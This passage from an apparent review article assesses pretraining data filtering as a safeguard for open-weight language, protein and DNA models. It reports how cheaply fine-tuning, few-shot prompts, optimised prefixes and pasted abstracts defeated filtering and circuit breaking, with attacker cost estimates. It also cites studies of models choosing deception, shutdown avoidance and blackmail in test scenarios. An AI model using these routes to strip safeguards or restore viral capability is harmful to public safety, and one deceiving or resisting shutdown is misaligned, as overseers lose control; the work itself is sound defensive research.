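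The general ability tests by Sam and colleagues also hint that timing matters. They trained their models on only safe text until a set point, then added the rewritten pages and other safety data. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model that had this extra data from the start scored 12.7%, compared with 5.8% for the model that got it after 60% of training and 6.0% for the one that never got it. The late data seems to have added little factual knowledge, even though 240 billion tokens of training remained. But this is a side result from one model per condition, and most of the other tests show no such pattern.

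### Timing experiments on behaviour

Sam and colleagues tested whether models comply with harmful requests, not what knowledge they contain. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Besides the rewritten pages, the safety data included examples of refusals and, in some runs, a tag that marked harmful passages. They introduced this data at the start of training, after 20% of it or after 60%. They trained another model only on safe text throughout, which amounts to ordinary filtering.

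Before further training, the model that had read only safe text was the least safe, and the models that began receiving safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest. Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for one pass on the GSM8K mathematics problems. After that, introducing the safety data at about 20% held up best when the models generated text in the usual way, but introducing it from the beginning was better when they used the harm tags to discard risky continuations as they wrote. Models that started later had also seen less safety data, but Sam and colleagues point out that more of it did not consistently make a model safer.

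The fine-tuning in this study was benign, so the results don't show how the models would withstand a deliberate attack. They show that leaving out harmful text can work less well for controlling behaviour than for limiting knowledge. A model may need to have seen some harmful requests to recognise and refuse them.

Tice and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can change late in training. They gave models, in the role of an AI assistant, scenarios with one acceptable choice and one misaligned choice, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. Starting from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* data and models, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. Some models received these documents throughout training, some only during annealing, and some only in a final stage covering the last 1% of training.

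After post-training, the model given the synthetic documents in both stages made the misaligned choice 13.2% of the time. The model given them only in the final stage did so 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. Filtering reduced misaligned choices less than adding documents did. Before post-training, removing most discussion of AI from both stages lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, while adding the documents to both stages lowered it to 9%.

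These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to change a finished model's behaviour, but they provide little evidence about removing its knowledge. The late documents gave the model examples of what to do, whereas filtering data late in training adds nothing that would replace or erase a fact the model has already learned.

### Filtering only the continued training of an existing model

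Filtering all further training data for a base model that was trained on unfiltered data keeps the model from learning more about the forget domain, but probably does little to make its existing knowledge harder to recover. Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to behave as if it had never learned Korean, and fine-tuning still quickly restored the language. Continued training on filtered text is a weaker intervention, because nothing in it trains the model away from the subject.

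*Exclusive Unlearning* takes a more drastic approach, which is to keep only what the model needs and make it forget the rest, but a little fine-tuning partly reversed the forgetting. The paper also describes training a model with random weights on the approved text alone, so that there would be no old knowledge to revive. That model scored nearly 0% because it never learned to produce basic language. A developer who wants a model that never learned the unwanted material therefore needs a filtered pretraining corpus, not just a filtered fine-tuning set.

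Late filtering could still be worthwhile if the base model knows little about the subject. For example, general web text may teach a model some virology, while the scientific papers used in annealing supply much of the expert detail. A developer can check by testing the base model on the forget domain before continuing its training. If it already scores well, filtering the remaining data will come too late to keep out most of the knowledge that matters.

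Continuing to train a filtered model on unfiltered data is probably a more serious mistake. O'Brien and colleagues report in their blog post that fine-tuning on biothreat papers raised the filtered models' scores. A developer who leaves such papers in the annealing data therefore does some of the training that an attacker would otherwise have to do after the model's release.

Testing this directly would be fairly cheap. O'Brien and colleagues have released models filtered at both stages and at neither, along with filtered and unfiltered checkpoints from just before annealing. Two more annealing runs would complete the comparison, one training the unfiltered checkpoint on filtered data and the other training the filtered checkpoint on unfiltered data. Going by the compute they report for a full training run, each would take about 1,400 GPU-hours, or roughly $7,000 at $5 per GPU-hour. Researchers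 could then run the same fine-tuning attack on all four models.

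## Where has filtering failed to hold?

Filtering has held up badly in two areas. In models trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of text, fine-tuning restored much of the withheld ability for around $100 of computing time or less. In language models, filtering out toxic text gave little protection against fine-tuning that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests.

### Removing viruses from protein models

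A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats the chain as text with one token per amino acid. During training, the model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Biologists use such models to estimate, for example, whether a mutation will stop a protein from working.

Developers typically release biological models with open weights, and filtering the training data has been the main safeguard. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

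Maiwald and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this safeguard. They trained models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, at five sizes ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full training set had about 49.5 million protein sequences. Four filters, which they call tiers, removed different amounts of the data.

| Filter | What it removed | Share of sequences |
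|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.8% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

At 3 billion parameters, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

Their main measure is the loss on proteins kept out of training:

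loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | the rest of the protein)

Here n is the number of amino acids in the protein, xᵢ is the amino acid at position i, and p is the probability the model assigns to xᵢ when that position is hidden. A lower loss means better predictions.

The filters worked as intended. In the largest model, the tier 0 filter raised the loss on viral proteins by about 0.26, so the model gave the correct amino acid roughly 23% less probability than the unfiltered model did. The loss on other proteins hardly changed at any model size. The filter removed more viral ability from larger models, because unfiltered models improved faster with size on viral proteins than filtered ones did.

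Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the extra loss when Maiwald and colleagues applied tier 1 to the largest model. They were also the only family for which that model clearly became worse at predicting the effects of mutations. Its score for the influenza family barely changed. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses better than any other family, so filtering had more predictive ability to remove there.

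### What it cost to bring the ability back

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that tier 1 had removed. The next table shows how much of this training the tier 0 models needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The extra loss is an average over all viral proteins, while the recovery figures are for proteins from unclassified viruses and from phages (viruses that infect bacteria).

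| Parameters | Extra loss from filtering | Compute to reach parity | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.007 | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 0.05% |
| 35 million | 0.020 | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 0.05% |
| 150 million | 0.086 | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs | 0.08% to 0.13% |
| 650 million | 0.161 | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs | 0.29% to 0.33% |
| 3 billion | 0.259 | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs | 0.25% to 0.42% |

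The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring the same model's ability to predict the effects of mutations took at most about half as much compute.

Performance recovered sooner on the viruses that matter more for misuse, at least in the 650-million-parameter model. Recovery on pathogens on official control lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs of training. Performance on other human viruses, which filtering had affected most, had already recovered by the first test, at about 0.6 exaFLOPs. The training made the model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the viral gap it closed.

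The attacker needed 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to make the largest filtered model match the unfiltered one. That is 28% to 47% of the roughly 2.8 billion tokens of viral proteins that the unfiltered model trained on during pretraining, assuming viral proteins are about as long as others. The attack was still cheap because viral proteins are a small part of the data and a model with 3 billion parameters is cheap to train.

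The data was also easy to get, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore leave data collection out of their estimate, but warn that this omission may not be reasonable for other kinds of data. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, hope that a shortage of suitable text will hinder attackers.

The study shows that filtering takes little fine-tuning to undo in protein models, but it has no unlearned model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether unlearning would take even less. It also includes only one model for each combination of size and filter, trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2 models. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped, so longer pretraining would probably have given the attacker more to restore.

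### Does the attacker need the missing viruses?

An attacker who has no viral sequences might still get some of the ability back by training on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues tested this by training the largest tier 0 model on 122 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. They then tested how well it ranked mutations in viral proteins, where a score of 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 would mean no relation to the laboratory results.

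| Model | Before this training | After non-viral data only | After adding 13 viral sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model's score | 0.141 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Share of the original gap closed | none | 63% | 82% |
| Distance behind an unfiltered model with the same training | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.063 |

Most of the 63% gain from non-viral data probably came from learning how to rank mutations in general, rather than from restoring what filtering had removed. The unfiltered model also improved when given the same training, and the filtered model's distance behind it shrank by only about a fifth. On 16 other sets of viral measurements, unrelated to any in the training data, the non-viral training closed only 33% of the original gap.

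Filtering still did worse here than in the *Deep Ignorance* study, where fine-tuning on Wikipedia left the filtered models' biothreat scores unchanged. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the protein measurements trained the model on the task it was tested on, while Wikipedia articles don't train a model to answer virology questions.

Maiwald and colleagues repeated the main attack without any retroviruses in the fine-tuning data, because retroviruses had suffered so much of the damage that they might also have been driving the recovery. At every model size, the other viral families still returned to parity with about as much fine-tuning as before. In the 650-million-parameter model, human viruses from other families reached parity in at most 2,000 steps, or about 520 million tokens.

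That test shows that the other families can recover without retroviral data, but not that a model could learn about retroviruses from other families. Another experiment suggests that such transfer is weak. When a filter removed some viral families and left the rest in the training data, the 650-million-parameter model became worse mainly at the removed families. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for controls on access to dangerous sequence data, since an attacker would need data on the particular family.

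### Recovery in a filtered DNA model

Evo 2 is a more realistic target because its developers filtered its pretraining data for safety before release. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, attacked the 7-billion-parameter version. Their set of tests, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral genomes, the effects of mutations and how deadly a virus is.

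For the genomes, Evo 2 was fine-tuned on all but one member of a viral group, then tested on the one left out. This was done both with species in the same genus and with genera in the same family, which are more distantly related.

When the fine-tuning data included close relatives of the held-out species, Evo 2 needed at most 50 steps to predict that species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its pretraining. This took 0.72 GPU-hours, or about $3. Recovery across genera was much harder. In one family, 1,000 steps improved predictions for the held-out genus by about 20%, but they remained worse than those for harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

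The mutation test used laboratory data on proteins from human viruses. Evo 2's average score rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 GPU-hours. Wei and colleagues point out that the final score is close to that of ESM-2, whose developers did not filter out viruses. But ESM-2 processes proteins instead of DNA and has a different design, so we can't infer from its score what an unfiltered Evo 2 would have achieved.

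Wei and colleagues got similar results without fine-tuning. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activations, scored 0.159 on a similar mutation test. Another probe predicted, with a correlation of 0.46, how deadly different influenza strains are to mice. They conclude that Evo 2 had acquired latent knowledge of viruses despite the filter.

That conclusion is only partly convincing, because the probes themselves learned from viral measurements. The same method applied to Llama 3.1 8B, a text model that had not been trained to read DNA, reached about 0.10 on mutations and 0.26 on influenza, more than half of Evo 2's score on each. The rest of each Evo 2 score may come from patterns that viral genes share with other genes, which a filter on viruses can't remove.

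The recovered ability is also modest. Wei, Siegel and Henderson caution in their blog post *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a mutation score of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on phages. They measured perplexity, a form of the loss, so lower values again mean better predictions.

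| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 training viruses | Perplexity on 12 held-out viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on phages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The model learned its training viruses well but improved much less on held-out viruses, where its lead over the phage version was not statistically significant.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. None of the three versions had been trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, and the other two did no better than chance. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8.

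These results show that fine-tuning improved a filtered model, but not how much of the filter's effect it reversed. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without filtering. If an unfiltered Evo 2 would also have scored about 0.6 on the antibody test, fine-tuning reversed the filter's effect completely. If it would have scored 0.8, most of the effect remained. Black and colleagues also had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once from a million letters to 4,096, which may have damaged the model.

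GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an outside assessment, treats both Evo 2 studies as evidence that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. That seems about right, although the within-genus result suggests the delay can be very short when close relatives are available.

### Two verdicts from similar budgets

O'Brien and colleagues, who studied language models, describe filtering as tamper-resistant, while Maiwald and colleagues, who studied protein models, conclude that it is not a robust safeguard by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took part in both studies. Writing about the language-model study, it reports that filtering can be more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. In its summary of the protein study, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*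 (2026), it calls filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

The attacks that led to these conclusions cost about the same. The table also includes the mutation attack on Evo 2, and all three cost estimates assume $4 per GPU-hour.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | ESM-2 models | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
| GPU-hours | about 10 | 12 to 20 | about 29 |
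| Cost | about $42 | $47 to $79 | about $116 |
| Standard for recovery | Unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning | Unfiltered model without fine-tuning | A different model that had trained on viruses |
| Result | Still behind | Level | Nearly level |

Much of the disagreement comes from how long the researchers fine-tuned their models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens, when their filtered models were still behind. The largest protein model was also behind at that point, and it had not reached parity on viral proteins even after 786 million tokens. If Maiwald and colleagues had also stopped at 305 million tokens, they could have reported that their filter withstood the attack. Nobody has tested whether the filtered language models would catch up after 800 million tokens or more.

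The standard for recovery also differed. A filtered language model had to match a baseline trained on the same biothreat papers, while a protein model had to match a baseline with no extra training, which is easier. In the mutation tests, the recovered protein model scored slightly higher than its baseline.

The groups also judge filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with circuit breaking and similar methods, and it does very well by that standard. Maiwald and colleagues compare the cost of the attack with what an attacker could afford, and $79 is not much of an obstacle. They also describe strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far. The two verdicts are compatible because filtering can resist tampering better than other safeguards and still be cheap to defeat.

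### Is filtering harder to undo in larger models?

In the protein study, the share of pretraining needed to undo filtering rose with model size, but Rathi and Radford found that it fell with size in language models. The difference matters because the models that worry developers most are far larger than any in either study.

Larger models needed more tokens to recover, although Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer. They learned more from each step, but not enough to offset how much further behind filtering had left them. The smallest models had so little viral ability to begin with that there was almost nothing to restore.

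Maiwald and colleagues have good evidence that the share rises up to 650 million parameters, but weaker evidence beyond that. The 650-million-parameter model needed 0.29–0.33% of its pretraining tokens and the 3-billion-parameter model needed 0.25–0.42%, so the share could have risen or fallen between them. They note that the two models' compute ranges don't overlap, but each token takes about four times as much compute in the larger model, so compute would have risen even with the same number of tokens. The mutation results do support a continued rise, from 0.04–0.08% to 0.08–0.13%.

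Part of the conflict may come from measuring the attacker's tokens as a share of pretraining tokens. All the protein models trained on the same number of tokens, so the share rises only when the attacker needs more tokens. When larger models get more pretraining text, as in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the share can fall even if the attacker needs about the same number of tokens. The same may be true of Rathi and Radford's models.

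The choice of test may explain some of the remaining difference. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could catch up partly by adapting to the style of medical papers, which their baseline had rarely seen. The protein models had no such easy gain, because their baseline had already trained on viral proteins. Large models may pick up a style especially quickly, which would make their filters look weaker, but nobody has tested this.

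Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but even a hundredfold increase would bring their most expensive case to only about $8,000.

### Filtering out toxic text

Filtering meant to prevent harmful behaviour has sometimes failed even when no attacker fine-tuned the model. In 2025, Maini and colleagues trained language models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. Li and colleagues (not the Li who led WMDP) ran similar experiments. O'Brien and colleagues report that, after safety training, both groups' filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than their unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

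O'Brien and colleagues then tested how well two of Maini and colleagues' models withstood fine-tuning. Both were instruction-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only one had trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers for five passes, or about 1,200 steps. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to 250 new requests on whether the model tried to comply and how correct and specific its answer was.

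The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant on average, and the advantage was inconsistent. They were also much more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which show a model several examples of compliance before the real request. In the main study, by contrast, filtering biothreat papers withstood about 9,300 steps of fine-tuning.

### Facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge here means precise facts that come from a small part of the training data, such as the details of a laboratory technique. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with a harmful request. It doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. The researchers suspect that filtering can durably prevent a model from acquiring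 this kind of knowledge, but not propensities.

The idea is plausible and consistent with other studies of model behaviour. In Sam and colleagues' tests, a model trained only on safe text was the least safe before further training. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices more by adding examples of good behaviour than by removing discussion of AI.

Engels and Nanda (2026), at Google DeepMind, found a similar problem in post-training. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* examines unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. Developers often train a model on example answers written by a teacher model. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples did not remove these two traits, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. The traits apparently came from the teacher through many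 examples that looked harmless. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data carry them. They studied the filtering of post-training data, so their findings support the general idea that filtering can fail more than they support any claim about pretraining.

There is little direct evidence for the distinction between facts and tendencies. The toxicity test differed from the main *Deep Ignorance* experiment in model size, filter, attack data and scoring, and any of these might have contributed to the result. O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that it applies to large models, and they present the distinction as a hypothesis. No experiment has withheld both a body of facts and a tendency from the same model and then tried to restore each.

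The weak result also has a simpler possible explanation. Instruction training teaches a model to answer whatever it is asked, and safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on compliant answers may have removed the refusals from both models. In that case, the test measured how durable refusal training is, and filtering out toxic web pages made little difference because it doesn't change a model's tendency to comply or refuse.

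Results from biological models show that the distinction between knowledge and tendencies doesn't fully predict where filtering will hold. The patterns in a viral genome are closer to knowledge than to a tendency, yet Evo 2 needed only 50 steps of training on close relatives of a withheld species to predict that species. With more distant relatives, it made little progress in 1,000 steps or more. How much of the withheld material a model can infer from other data may therefore matter as much as whether that material is knowledge or a tendency. Virology questions probably fall between these cases, since an attacker can work out some answers from general biology but has to learn others one at a time.

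## What do post-training safeguards add to a filtered model?

Post-training safeguards can stop a filtered model from using hazardous text that a user puts in its prompt, which filtering alone can't do. They also help against some other attacks that leave the weights unchanged. They add much less protection against fine-tuning, because a short run usually removes them and leaves only the filtering.

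### Answering from a passage in the prompt

Filtering removes facts about a subject from the training data, but the model still learns to understand text, so it can get the missing facts from a scientific paper that a user pastes in or from a search tool. Circuit breaking might prevent this, because it disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text wherever the text comes from.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the WMDP biology collection. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions. Each question had to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, hard for a non-expert without it, and trivial for anyone who had it. The models saw only the question in the closed-book version of the test, and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

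Both the filtered models and the unfiltered baseline did well on the open-book test, in which the prompt contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models less likely to answer correctly.

In the open-book test, a model only has to find a stated fact in a short text. The test doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine several long papers into a working plan, or how much the model would help someone who already has the papers. It also doesn't show how much circuit breaking hurts legitimate use. A model that can't answer questions about a hazardous abstract may also struggle with a legitimate virology paper, but O'Brien and colleagues don't report an open-book test on harmless biology.

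A filtered model can still read material that was withheld from its training, which can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter its model and then connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. A circuit-broken model would be less useful for this.

### How the combination withstands other attacks

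O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to filtered models, with and without latent adversarial training, and repeated their other attacks, including a few-shot prompt that put 16 solved questions before the real one and an optimised prefix added to the prompt. They published most of the results as graphs, so the table gives the direction of each effect instead of a score.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
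|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract in the prompt | Little protection | Resists | Resists |
| Few-shot prompt | Better than no safeguard | Better than filtering | Resists |
| Optimised prefix | Better than circuit breaking on average | Weaker than filtering | Little change |
| Altered activations | Weak on multiple choice, strong on cloze | With latent adversarial training, better than filtering on multiple choice but worse on cloze | More resistant than filtering alone |
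| Fine-tuning on biothreat papers | Slow recovery | Quick recovery | Slow recovery, perhaps slightly slower than with filtering alone |
| Fine-tuning, then abstract in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The two safeguards have different weaknesses, so the combination covers more attacks than either alone. The gain against fine-tuning, however, is doubtful. In their list of released models, O'Brien and colleagues say that the model combining strong filtering, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training has state-of-the-art tamper resistance. But when they present the results, they say only that circuit breaking "might offer slight improvements" under fine-tuning. Most of that model's resistance to fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the filter.

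The last row of the table shows the most serious failure. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the open-book test, every safeguard failed. This is probably because fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking, which was the only thing that stopped the model from using the abstract. The filter still slowed the model's relearning of biology, but this didn't help because the answer was in the abstract.

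The fine-tuning step might not require text on the forget domain. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking in the unfiltered model, although O'Brien and colleagues don't report running the open-book test afterward. If the attack works with Wikipedia fine-tuning, a shortage of biothreat text for training would do little to stop it, though the attacker would still need a relevant passage for each question.

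### Teaching the model false facts

Developers could also train a filtered model on falsehoods to fill the gap in its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with false biology papers. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2025 that training on synthetic documents could change a model's beliefs.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP biology papers in two ways. The weak version was meant to look plausible to a non-expert, so it changed numbers, technical terms and organism names but left common knowledge alone. The strong version kept each paper's subject and replaced the rest with high-school cell biology vocabulary. In the example they wrote to guide Claude, the anthrax bacterium became "a nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

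Strongly filtered models trained on these papers seemed to learn slightly more slowly under fine-tuning when tested with multiple-choice questions. The training did not improve resistance to the other attacks, and biothreat scores often rose.

Shortcuts in the tests may explain the higher scores. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that the papers never taught a coherent set of false beliefs, because Claude rewrote each one separately. Two papers might give the same virus different false hosts, for example, so the model wouldn't see any one falsehood often enough to learn it. A better-designed set of documents might therefore be more effective. Casper and colleagues still list false information as a possible complement to refusal training and unlearning, and they consider editing a model's beliefs without side effects an unsolved problem.

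O'Brien and colleagues also tried a similar approach on harmful behaviour. They trained Maini and colleagues' small models, which had been pretrained with and without toxic text, to answer harmful requests with plausible but useless instructions. This too gave little protection against attacks meant to make the models comply. Circuit breaking was effective on the same models, so a post-training safeguard may add more where filtering does little by itself.

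### Does ignorance make refusal harder to teach?

A filtered model may still need refusal training, because without it the model can answer questions on the missing subject with confident nonsense. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford asked their chat-trained models how to tell a cold from Covid. The model trained with token removal replied that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

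Earlier studies gave reason to expect that a filtered model's ignorance would make safeguards harder to add. They had found that models whose training data contained less toxicity were worse at recognising toxic text and harder to train to respond well to it. Rathi and Radford first checked whether their filtered models could still recognise medical text, by fitting a simple classifier to each model's activations to label tokens as medical or not. The classifier did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the baseline, and the gap shrank as models grew.

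They then trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions. The training data paired common health questions with one-sentence refusals, and everyday requests from Alpaca with normal answers. They chose Alpaca partly because its wording resembles that of the health questions, which made it harder for a model to separate the two by style, and they removed its medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each model refused new questions from both sets. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

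| Pretraining | Refusals on health questions | Refusals on everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline rate | Few |
| Token removal | About twice the baseline rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the baseline rate | Few |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than on everyday requests | Nearly as often as on health questions |

The doubling is less impressive than it sounds because the refusal training was fairly weak. No model can refuse more than 100% of questions, so the unfiltered model must have refused at most about half of the health questions after being trained to refuse them. A developer who trained an unfiltered model more thoroughly would leave less room for improvement.

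The poor result for document filtering may also depend on the form of the refusal. Rathi and Radford repeated the experiment with a single special token in place of a written refusal. The document-filtered model then lagged only slightly on health questions and rarely refused everyday requests, though token removal still gave the best results.

Their explanation is that refusing medical questions is easier for a filtered model than recognising toxicity. Toxic language consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless text, so a model has to rely on context to recognise it. A model trained with token removal has rarely seen medical words, so it can learn to refuse whenever the words are unfamiliar. This also fits the weaker result for loss masking, which still exposes the model to medical words during pretraining.

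They tested this explanation by measuring how well their smallest models could distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Models trained with token filtering were much worse at this than the baseline, but about as good at separating both subjects from non-medical text. A developer who filters out several subjects may therefore find it hard to train the model to treat them differently.

A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about obscure subjects, which everyday requests from Alpaca would not reveal. Fine-tuning on medical text would make the words familiar and might weaken the refusals. Rathi and Radford did not attack the refusals with hostile prompts or fine-tuning, or test whether the models refused when a passage supplied the answer. They conclude that safeguards before and after pretraining can compound. Their experiment shows that a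 model can still learn to refuse after token removal, but it doesn't show that the combination is harder to break.

### Unlearning a subject that the model barely knows

None of the main filtering studies has applied TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, to a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi leave a comparison with TAR to future work. The nearest substitute is the latent adversarial training that O'Brien and colleagues combined with circuit breaking. They describe the combination as algorithmically similar to TAR, but say the main difference is that its simulated attacker changes activations instead of weights. This difference is important here because a fine-tuning attacker changes the weights.

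The best measurements from 2026 are for RMU, which Glarou and Jaggi applied to models pretrained with document filtering. The next table shows their results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The loss columns show how much less probability each model assigned to the correct answers to test questions than an unfiltered model did, so higher numbers are worse. The model in the last row was also periodically trained against medical text during pretraining.

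| Safeguard | Extra loss on medical answers | Extra loss on biology answers | Tokens needed for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token removal | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Before the attack, RMU seemed the strongest safeguard. It nearly quadrupled the extra loss on medical answers, but it also did the most damage to the model's knowledge of biology, which the model was supposed to keep. An attacker needed only about 50,000 more tokens to overcome it, or about 25 passages of 2,048 tokens.

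With RMU added, the attacker needed 0.04 or 0.05 million more tokens of fine-tuning at all four model sizes, so RMU seems to have added a small, fixed amount of work. The loss on medical text also supports this. It fell steeply at the start of fine-tuning and approached that of the model with filtering alone. After that, the attacker was effectively fine-tuning a model with filtering alone.

Suppression during pretraining was far more durable, but its advantage depends on the test. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest model for about 16 million tokens, or 0.08% as many as in pretraining. At that point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, but no worse than the one with token removal. So suppression's ninefold advantage over token removal in delaying parity on medical papers did not lead to a lasting advantage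 on medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test suppression and token removal together.

### When would the strengths add up?

O'Brien and colleagues present their combined safeguards as defence in depth, an idea from safety engineering also called the Swiss cheese model. Each layer has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. The chance that an attack gets past two layers is:

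P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If two layers of defense are independent, the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails, so if each fails against 10% of attacks, both would fail against only 1%. A filter and a post-training safeguard are not independent when the attacker can fine-tune. Any fine-tuning long enough to teach a filtered model biology will almost certainly have removed the circuit breaking already, so the chance that the safeguard fails, given that the filter has failed, is close to 1.

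The effort needed can still add up. If an attacker can remove the post-training safeguard and then teach the missing subject, the total is roughly:

tokens for both ≈ tokens to remove the safeguard + tokens to teach the subject

Adding a safeguard that takes 0.05 million tokens to remove helps very little, however well it performs before the attack. The attacker could need even fewer tokens than the sum of those needed to remove the safeguard and to learn the filtered knowledge, because training on the forget domain does both at once. To add much more protection, a safeguard would have to slow down the learning itself. Suppression during pretraining seems to do this, perhaps because it shapes the model throughout training and leaves no intact filtered model for the attacker to recover.

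The layers would also need to miss different documents. Glarou and Jaggi used the same classifier to choose which documents to filter out and which to train against. If the classifier missed a medical document, the model trained on it normally and never trained against it. They point out that suppression can counteract what the model learns from such documents only if its effects extend beyond the documents used for suppression. Choosing the two sets by different methods would make it less likely that both miss the same material.

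Finally, an attacker should not be able to remove one layer without dealing with the other. A company that keeps its weights private can arrange this by screening prompts and answers on its own computers. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering could make this screening easier, because an advanced model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason about it at length, giving the company more text to check. If the weights are open, an attacker can remove the safeguards one at a time and check the result after each step. Casper and colleagues note that developers have trained tamper-resistant models against only narrow classes of attack, and suggest that training against a wider range might give broader protection. For a filtered model, that range would have to include attacks that fine-tune the model and then add a passage to the prompt.

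Measuring two safeguards separately can't establish how strong they are together. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* also reports that a model's measured resistance can change with the attacker's setup even when its knowledge does not. Researchers therefore need to attack the combined model and look for the easiest sequence of steps that defeats its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models with and without circuit breaking, so other groups can run these attacks without pretraining their own models.

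## How far can filtering be relied on when weights are released?

Filtering can slow an attacker who wants to restore the missing knowledge, but it probably won't stop one who has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. It also does little against someone who puts the missing information in the prompt or lets the model search for it. The remaining protection depends on what the attacker finds hardest to get and on whether another open-weight model already offers the same capability.

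### Compute, data and skill

The cost of compute is unlikely to stop many attackers. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models cost about $50. That attack did not fully restore the missing knowledge, but even 20 times as much fine-tuning would cost only about $1,000.

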